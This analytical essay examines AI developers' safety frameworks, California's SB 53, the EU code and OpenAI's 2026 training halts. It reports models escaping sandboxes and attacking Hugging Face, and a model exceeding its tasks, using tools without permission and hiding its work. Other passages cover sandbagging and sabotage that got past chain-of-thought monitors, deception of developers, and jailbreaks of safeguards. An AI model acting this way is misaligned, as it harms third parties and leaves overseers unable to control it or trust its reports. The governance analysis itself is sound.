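By contrast, it examined the safeguards against customers' misuse at length. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that reliably get around a model's restrictions, and found six complete ones in the automated monitor. The UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these flaws didn't need to delay the launch because it had other layers of protection and could fix the gaps later. The SAG found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. Critics could reasonably disagree,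 but in this case the group did assess the protection that the framework called for.

### What California's law adds

The Midas Project could allege a breach of the law in its complaint because California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, had taken effect on January 1. The law's main duties apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, later said it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

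The statute requires a framework to cover ten subjects. One is how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. Another is the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company follows its own procedures. The statute doesn't specify who must make the decision, require an advisory committee, or prevent a chief executive from overruling one. A company could satisfy the governance requirement by describing a committee that advises the executive who makes the decision.

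The law therefore treats an override and a skipped review differently. Suppose the developer of Heron, our invented model, publishes a framework that requires a committee to review every new model before the chief executive decides whether to launch it. If the chief executive launches Heron against the committee's advice, the company has followed its framework, but if a product manager calls Heron a minor update and never sends it for review, the company has probably broken the law. OpenAI has more discretion than Heron's developer because its rules let the chief executive decide without the SAG's participation.

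The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, but it makes an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. That exception could matter in a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI disclosed its reading of the rule on the day of the launch and the phrase it relied on appeared in the framework. A court might reject that reading and still find that the company held it honestly.

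OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the launch, which would have looked bad but been lawful. Altman had the power to approve the change, and the law would have required the company to publish it, with reasons, within 30 days. Johnston called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because companies can choose their own plan and change it when they need to.

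Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. In the simple override model used earlier, a chief executive who faced $20 million in personal and company costs for attempting an override would accept a halt costing up to $75 million. A $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would raise that limit to $76.25 million. If delay costs $10 million a week, the company would wait about 21 hours longer. Several violations would cost more, and an investigation brings bad publicity and legal bills, but the fine alone would be very small for a company that investors valued at $730 billion.

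California's AI safety law covers fewer accidents than many people expected. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI didn't have to report its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt and the models were taking part in a safety evaluation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED he still thought it was strong. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that by September he was calling the gap a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

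In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law it had lobbied against a year before, so that developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for signs of breaking into other systems. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said this could burden smaller competitors but accepted that the protections might also be necessary. Whatever OpenAI's motives, if a duty binds every large developer, each loses less by halting, since a rival can't gain by skipping the same work. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes laws on safety frameworks and incident reports that New York and Illinois have also passed.

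### What came of the complaint

No fine or court ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied.

The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked without human direction for days, so it would be much harder to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. Johnston asked, "where are the safeguards now" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...*). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had reached the Critical threshold, and said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. The July models included one that was newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the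 same autonomy five months earlier. But it suggests that OpenAI had little time to build the safeguards it said the earlier model didn't yet need.

By then OpenAI had also made its Frontier Governance Framework the document it had to follow under SB 53. The disputed sentence is in the older Preparedness Framework, so someone bringing February's complaint today would probably have to find a matching promise in the newer document.

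In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law at least three times that year. The Frontier Governance Framework defines three tiers of risk for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It also covers harmful manipulation, but without tiers. Nolan and Forlini reported that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

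The wording gives OpenAI some room here too, because the company promised to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory". But it also wrote that it reviews the tier for each kind of risk before accepting the remaining risk. If it did this review for Astra, it could have published the result. The critics have a fairly strong case if it skipped the review. California separately requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

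When Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit that followed in November accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public" (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims rest on older laws, so they needn't depend on what OpenAI chose to promise in its framework.

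### Who has to be responsible under the European code

The European Union's code of practice goes further into how a company should organise itself. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows it can use this to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. The code asks companies to allocate four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

- A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risks.
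- Senior executives own the risks that come from their part of the business, such as research or products.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and should not also run research or product development.
- Internal auditors or outside assessors check that the arrangements are adequate and report to the overseeing body.

This is close to the three lines of defence that banks use, with the board above them. Under the code, companies have some freedom to arrange the roles differently, and they should give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

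A chief executive can still make the final decision on a release under the code. The monitoring executive has no veto, and the overseeing body supervises the process but doesn't have to approve each model. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code doesn't specify who must apply them. Altman could overrule the SAG and still comply if OpenAI had assessed the risk properly and could justify calling it acceptable.

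The requirement for a separate monitoring executive would still make some overrides harder, because someone senior, with no product to ship, would know about the objection and have a duty to follow it up. OpenAI names the board of its Irish company as the overseer for EU purposes in its published framework, but doesn't say which executives hold the other roles. The published framework is only a summary, so the full version may name them.

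In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaching their duties under the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in turnover. A fine that large could exceed the cost of several months' delay, but the Commission would first have to show a breach, and a chief executive's decision to overrule a committee would not be one by itself.

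## OpenAI's training pause and cancelled release in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, held back its largest planned training run, and cancelled a model planned for release in October. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. Under OpenAI's rules, Sam Altman could have overruled any adviser who wanted these halts, so they are evidence of what a chief executive with the final say will do.

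Several of the halts overlapped, and none of them stopped all of the company's work.

| What OpenAI stopped | When the halt began | When it ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet | July, right after the Hugging Face incident | Project by project | Runs without those abilities |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | July | After two weeks | Work on customer products |
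| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | By August 18 | August 28 | Smaller training runs |
| Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | August 7 | Project by project | Astra work that met the rules |
| Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models | September 25 | October 1 | Sales of released models |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | September 28 | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead | Sales of released models |

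### The Hugging Face incident

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks. The models were meant to stay in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, but some escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI had not named and later deactivated.

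The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* counted at least three escapes in three weeks, all with the models' safeguards deliberately lowered, which left the sandbox as the main protection. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it had been using for customers at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the attack. A committee that reviewed only releases would have had nothing to stop, because the danger arose in the company's own testing.

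OpenAI said in August that it had also not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. It said it had concentrated on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it thought carried the most risk.

OpenAI first responded by stopping research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then went through the other projects one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. During this training, a model may practise with tools for a long time, so it can have many of the same opportunities to escape as a model taking a hacking test. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring.

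### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra, OpenAI's next big model, was not involved in the July attack. But in early August it did so well on coding and hacking tests that, on the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold. The company announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

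Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported.

The wording of the August finding mattered because a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7 OpenAI said only that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it kept developing the model wherever the work met the new rules. It had described the safeguards by the time it confirmed the rating on September 1, so it never stopped all development of the model. OpenAI could fairly reply that it also announced stricter controls on August 7, and that acting on a suspicion is more cautious than waiting for proof. It had been less cautious in February, when it treated a lack of evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy as a reason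 not to require safeguards.

On August 18 OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Heath (2026) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was shifting resources towards safety. According to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development*, Altman told Heath that "it is a good time to slow down" and attributed the decision to research results showing "various degrees of misalignment".

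### What ended the August halts

OpenAI said it wanted to do smaller training runs and tests before the largest run, to see how the models behaved, whether the safeguards worked, and whether there was enough evidence of alignment, meaning that the models did what people intended. It restarted the large run on August 28, ten days after saying this.

OpenAI explained the restart on September 1 by saying that the new safety and security requirements were in place. The announcement contains encouraging results for Astra but none from the smaller experiments OpenAI had wanted before going ahead with the run, so outsiders can't tell whether those experiments went well or how good the results had to be. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at that point.

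The results for Astra were also OpenAI's main argument for releasing the model. In one test, based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI placed decoys around the assigned work to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the block. Astra also refused 91.5% of cyberattack requests in testing, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

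OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, using the April 2025 framework. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but had not done so. Only a small group of testers initially had access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, acknowledged a weakness in one of the company's main safeguards, which is to monitor a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI judged that the model's apparent improvement in behaviour mattered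 more than its being harder to monitor, though a careful reviewer might have wanted to wait until the monitoring improved too.

Later evidence made the good behaviour look less certain. On September 28 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that the model invented identities to deceive developers, argued against accurate security reviews from fake accounts, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real life. But Robert Kirk, who leads the testing team, said it also attacked targets it had said were real.

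The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI built its decoy test, which Astra passed, around the kind of task that had gone wrong in July, while the British researchers tested a different situation. A test modelled on the last accident is useful, but it is a narrow basis for concluding that a model will stay within its instructions.

### A second pause

On September 20, an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of its internet traffic, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The model briefly had limited internet access.

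OpenAI announced another training pause on September 25. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents did things no one had asked them to do while searching US government websites. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

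The halt lasted about six days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, after tightening its security and barring internet access during frontier training. OpenAI also began searching for other ways a model might escape.

This second escape casts doubt on the decision to end the first halt. In August OpenAI said it was designing its controls so that no single compromise could give a model unauthorised internet access. It restarted its largest run on August 28 because the new requirements were in place, and 23 days later a misconfiguration let a model out. The public doesn't know whether that model came from the same run. Either OpenAI had not applied the requirements everywhere it needed to, or they weren't strict enough.

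TechSpot also reported, in its headline, that a kill switch had failed. If so, the problem went beyond the decision to resume, because neither a chief executive nor a committee can enforce a halt if the controls for stopping a model don't work.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and might have announced it at its developer conference on September 29. The day before the conference, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the launch. OpenAI then confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

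OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises the Journal's account: the model went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission, using outside tools and services, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. A user who gets a false account of the work may not find out that the model exceeded its instructions.

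Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was better than its predecessor in some respects but fell short on "scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. In *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026), she describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Suppose a user asks Heron, our invented model, to repair a website, and Heron finds that it needs a password it doesn't have. Heron isn't much use if it gives up at once, but searching the user's email for the password, which may let it finish the job, is something the user never agreed to. Training a model to be more persistent can make it more likely to take such unauthorized steps.

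This halt was the hardest to dismiss as a response to bad publicity, because the company's own tests found the problem and no customer had used the model. The halt also fits the framework, since OpenAI had said that a model with Astra's hacking abilities needed a very high standard of alignment as well as monitoring.

The decision may have been less final than "cancelled" implies. Jackson reported that OpenAI would use the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while working on the safety failings. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and may be a corrected version of the withheld model. In that case, OpenAI lost a launch in October and had a replacement within about two months.

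### Who recommended the halts and who decided

OpenAI has explained what it stopped in much more detail than who made the decisions. In its four announcements about Astra between August 7 and September 3, OpenAI wrote that "we" concluded, paused or restarted something, and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

| Halt | Who recommended it | Who decided | Public role of the SAG and SSC |
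|---|---|---|---|
| July and August training halts | Not public | OpenAI; Altman defended the decision | SSC to oversee the investigation of the July attack |
| Limits on Astra work | Not public; followed internal tests and expert assessments | OpenAI | None known |
| September training pause | Not public | OpenAI | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Researchers raised concerns | OpenAI; Jain explained the decision | None known |

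Under the framework, the SAG should have reviewed the evidence on Astra and made a recommendation on its safeguards, and it may well have done so. The public doesn't know whether the SAG asked for these halts and Altman agreed, whether he ordered them himself, or whether the SSC insisted on them. OpenAI's rules let Altman act before any committee had met, which might have been sensible in the days after the July attack.

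Axios reported on August 18 that Sandhini Agarwal, the most recent SAG chair whose name is public, had left the company. So had Johannes Heidecke, the former head of safety systems. It isn't clear who chaired the SAG when OpenAI decided to restart the large run.

This gap in the record limits what the halts can show about overrides. If, for example, the SAG had asked for a six-week pause and Altman had agreed to only two weeks, OpenAI could have published the same announcements, and outsiders would have seen a chief executive stopping work for safety.

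### What the halts cost

OpenAI did not put a dollar figure on the delays to its research. On August 18, a significant number of Astra and hacking projects were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, so other research was probably delayed more.

The monitoring begins with detectors that check every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) a model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated the overhead at 20%, so models running on 1,000 chips need about 200 more for monitoring. OpenAI later extended this kind of monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. In some ways the monitoring is a better sign of commitment than a two-week pause, because the company has to keep paying for it after public attention has moved on.

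OpenAI was poorly placed to handle a delay. Altman told TIME that the company had made mistakes over the past year and that "we fell behind where we wanted to be", particularly in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model. iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026) described aggressive pressure from Anthropic at the same time.

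OpenAI gave up a launch just before its biggest developer event when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar wrote that people had expected a major improvement, especially at working without human help, and Jackson noted that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models in response. But OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. Cancelling GPT-6 Astra itself while customers were waiting for it would have been much more expensive.

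### Whether OpenAI would have stopped anyway

The favourable reading is that Altman had the power to continue and chose to stop. He did so while his company was behind and preparing to sell shares, and no law required him to. Jackson gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit". He also doubted that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra to make its technology look excitingly dangerous, since there were signs that investors disliked talk of safety problems.

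The less favourable reading is that the halts were short and partial, and outsiders were watching. The first training pause followed an attack on another company, and the second came within hours of an embarrassing disclosure. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first saying it couldn't rule out Critical abilities. The day before the launch, Altman told Axios (2026) that "we have much, much, much more capable models coming soon".

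A short pause can be long enough. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that pacing meant taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. If OpenAI could fix its sandboxes in two weeks, a third week would have achieved little. The more serious criticism is that OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough, and the September escape suggests that it misjudged this at least once.

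Public attention can also lead an executive to accept a halt they would otherwise overrule. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but also argued that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. In the earlier override model, an override attempt cost the chief executive $20 million, and they would accept a halt costing up to $75 million. Suppose that after a scandal, the threat of resignations and bad press raises the cost of an attempt to $60 million. The limit then becomes 50 + 60/0.8 = $125 million. A two-week halt at $50 million a week would cost $100 million, so it would hold after the scandal but not before it. These numbers are invented, but they show how an executive's decision could change even if their concern for the public did not.

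Neither reading explains everything. Outside pressure explains the two training pauses fairly well, but it explains the August 7 finding and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra less well, because both began with OpenAI's own tests. Together, the halts are good evidence that a chief executive with the final say won't always put a launch first. They are much weaker evidence that Altman would accept a long halt he disagreed with if few people outside the company knew about the danger.

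Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, objected that technology companies, rather than regulators, still decide what is safe. Jackson agreed, although he thought OpenAI had made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. Their objection would stand even if all of Altman's decisions had been correct, because his successor or the head of another company might decide differently.

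### The September statements on pace

By August the leading developers had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how the heads of several of these companies went further on September 12, all within nine hours. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing that companies had to pace the development of their models. He warned that rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI through SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman also agreed, and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed to "the right path forward".

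In principle, an agreement of this kind could make safety halts much cheaper. Suppose a delay to Heron costs its developer $10 million a week, of which $6 million comes from customers leaving for a rival's newer model. If the rival waits too, the cost falls to $4 million a week. A chief executive willing to lose $75 million could then delay Heron for almost 19 weeks instead of seven and a half. But this depends on the rival waiting, and the September statements did not oblige anyone to do so.

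Amodei proposed independent monitoring of models during development, followed by regulation of the whole industry and then of developers worldwide. The others endorsed this direction, though Hassabis said the details still needed work. Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had not yet agreed on what outside oversight or "slow" would mean. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their statements would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour.

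Some important competitors didn't join in. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dismissed the need for a coordinated slowdown. President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers, but Trump later said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Amodei thought American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. He argued that if they slowed down more, Chinese projects would overtake them and create a serious security risk.

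In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The postponement may have helped OpenAI by removing an immediate reason to hurry, since it no longer had to impress new shareholders that autumn. But the decision was OpenAI's own and didn't depend on its competitors slowing down.

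OpenAI paused training 13 days after the statements and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra three days after that. The new mood may have made both decisions easier, but the September escape and the model's poor test results were enough reason to stop. OpenAI still faced competition. Jackson thought that Anthropic might want to take advantage of any delay, and that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta had strong incentives to ignore safety concerns and catch up.

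## Anthropic's scaling policy, trust and public listing

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to approve a model, while OpenAI requires only one person's approval. The board has to approve any change to the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chooses most of the directors. On paper, this makes an override harder than at OpenAI. But Anthropic often revises the policy, and in February 2026 it dropped its general promise to pause when its safeguards fall behind its models.

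### How two people approve a model

The October 2024 version set up the joint decision, and both 2025 versions kept it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the steps.

Staff first write a Capability Report, in which they must argue that the model is safely below the company's thresholds and recommend whether to release it. If they can't make that argument, Anthropic treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Staff then write a Safeguards Report, in which they argue that the protections are good enough. Anthropic doesn't specify which team writes either report. Both go to the chief executive and the RSO, who make "the ultimate determination" and settle any questions about the release.

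Anthropic also promises to ask its own staff and outside experts for feedback, mainly to improve its methods. The two executives will "likely" seek this feedback before making high-stakes decisions. If the decision to launch Heron is not high-stakes, a critic's comments could arrive after the launch.

If the two executives decide to proceed, they must send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the LTBT before the company acts. Neither body has to approve, and Anthropic sets no waiting period, so the directors could receive the file the evening before Heron launches. They do not have to ask for it, though, whereas OpenAI has not promised its directors the same since 2025.

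### Whether the RSO can block the chief executive

The RSO can probably block Heron's release, at least on paper. The RSO's duties include "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions", so if the RSO refuses, the release lacks an approval the policy requires. The RSO can also order a full assessment of a model that wouldn't otherwise need one, and limit further training of a model that is just below a threshold.

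Anthropic has no rule for what happens if the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive disagree. According to a footnote, Anthropic will follow the judgment of the RSO "or" the chief executive where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous. The chief executive could therefore claim the right to decide what the RSO's approval means.

The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the RSO or who can remove them. If the chief executive can do both, they could get around a veto by replacing the RSO. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can stand up to the chief executive more easily than a mid-level employee could, but Kaplan also had research to run and a large stake in the company's success.

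No RSO is publicly known to have refused a release, but that doesn't settle whether the veto is real.

### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a stronger check than OpenAI's, where the chief executive decides on changes and the board can only reverse them. But the two people who would have to stop a model can also ask the board to change the policy's limits.

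Anthropic's first big revision of its scaling policy shows how an honest company can drift towards looser rules. In its public log of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it fell short during the policy's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tests it had specified, left out some basic methods for bringing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around a promised safety margin. It judged that none of these mattered much, which seems right. But it dealt with three of the four partly by changing the policy's text, for example by allowing six months between rounds of tests instead of three. The longer interval is reasonable, since rushed tests are worse than late ones, but if a company rewrites each rule it breaks, its policy will eventually stop constraining it.

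The change of May 14, 2025 matters more, because it came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Both Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and its successor require protection against "model-weight theft by non-state adversaries" for a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, but a footnote changed which potential thieves this requirement covers.

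| | Before May 14, 2025 | From May 14, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders the standard explicitly excludes | "Highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | All state-compromised insiders, and all "sophisticated" insiders |
| Who counts as sophisticated | Not relevant to the exclusion | Anyone who has access to systems that process the weights, or can request it |

Under the revised standard, Heron's developer has to protect the weights from theft by a sales employee who has no access to them, but not from theft by an engineer who can request an hour's access to the server, even though the engineer is much more likely to succeed.

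Anthropic argued that a weapons disaster would probably require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they are likelier to get one by tricking the model into dropping its restrictions than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so leaving those employees out barely affects the risk. The argument has some merit, but one engineer who posted the weights online would give everybody an unguarded model at once, so it depends almost entirely on such a theft being unlikely.

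Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision". No public evidence shows that the company would have failed the older standard. If it had, the policy would have required either substitute measures giving the same level of assurance or a halt, in the same month as a major launch. The amendment removed that possibility without anyone being overruled.

### The promise to pause

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It was the first company to publish a framework of this kind. Anthropic said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling outruns its safety work, as quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit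 Trust*.

By 2025, Anthropic's scaling policy specified that if a model needed ASL-3 security and the company lacked it, Anthropic would pause training of any model at least as capable. It also promised to warn staff that such pauses might happen. The one exception was that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without comparable safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

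On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and "more subjective than we would like". Under its rules at the time, a model was treated as having reached that threshold if the company couldn't rule it out. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced those rules with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which moved the safety levels to an appendix and put the company's commitments to delay a model in another, headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

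Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and appears to be the version still in force. It requires Anthropic to delay a model in only two situations, both of which concern a "highly capable" model, roughly one that can automate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and wait until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
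- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall protection before proceeding.

Neither rule requires a company to wait in a close race where at least one competitor is careless, which is also the situation a company is most likely to be in. Suppose Heron's developer has three close rivals, two careful and one reckless. It has no clear lead, and its competitors aren't all careful, so it doesn't have to wait. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either rule applies.

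In 2025 Anthropic promised to pause unless a rival was careless, but it now promises to delay only if its rivals are careful or far behind. It can still pause whenever it likes, and since April 2026 the policy has included a statement that it would "strongly consider" doing so in other cases. This is only a statement of intent, and a chief executive could still decide against a pause.

### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

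When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned a lot in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It argues mainly that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful company will lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to plan for.

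The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If a criminal can use a rival's equally capable model to plan an attack, holding Heron back achieves little. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make Heron itself any less likely to escape or sabotage its developer's work. If Heron's developer and one rival each have an independent 5% chance per year of losing control of a model, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is 9.75%. If Heron's developer pauses and the rival carries on as before, that chance falls to 5%. The pause would backfire only if it pushed the rival's own risk above 9.75%. That could happen if, for example, the rival took over the market and grew bolder, but it would have to be shown in each case.

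*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, defends the change. It anticipates that some people will be upset that the company is no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", but points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is true, and it's a fair reply to anyone who thought the old promise was unbreakable. But it also comes close to conceding the critics' point, because a promise that gives way under strong competition is weakest when delay would hurt the company most.

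*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* calls Anthropic's scaling policy "the mast it untied" and considers who else could say "not yet" to the company's next training run. In the essay's account, the trust is the only remaining candidate, because customers want the product, the partners financing Anthropic's computing power want a return, and public shareholders want their shares to rise.

The critics have the stronger argument about halts. Under the 2025 text, an employee or journalist could point to a missing security measure and say that Anthropic had promised to stop. Now they would first have to establish what its competitors were doing. The change is still defensible, because a company that expects to break a promise should withdraw it openly beforehand, and the new text states more plainly how little one company can guarantee.

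Anthropic offers more openness in exchange. Every three to six months it now publishes a Risk Report, which must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as risky. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public targets and "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had met two of the goals, one of which was to launch some ambitious research projects on security.

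### What the current rules require

The table compares the last version before the rewrite with the present one.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Capability and Safeguards Reports | Risk Report on all of the company's main models |
| Author | Staff, not specified | Internal subject matter experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive and RSO |
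| When the board and LTBT hear | Before the company proceeds | Promptly after the two executives approve |
| When the board and LTBT must approve | Never | When the case for proceeding rests largely on what other developers are doing |
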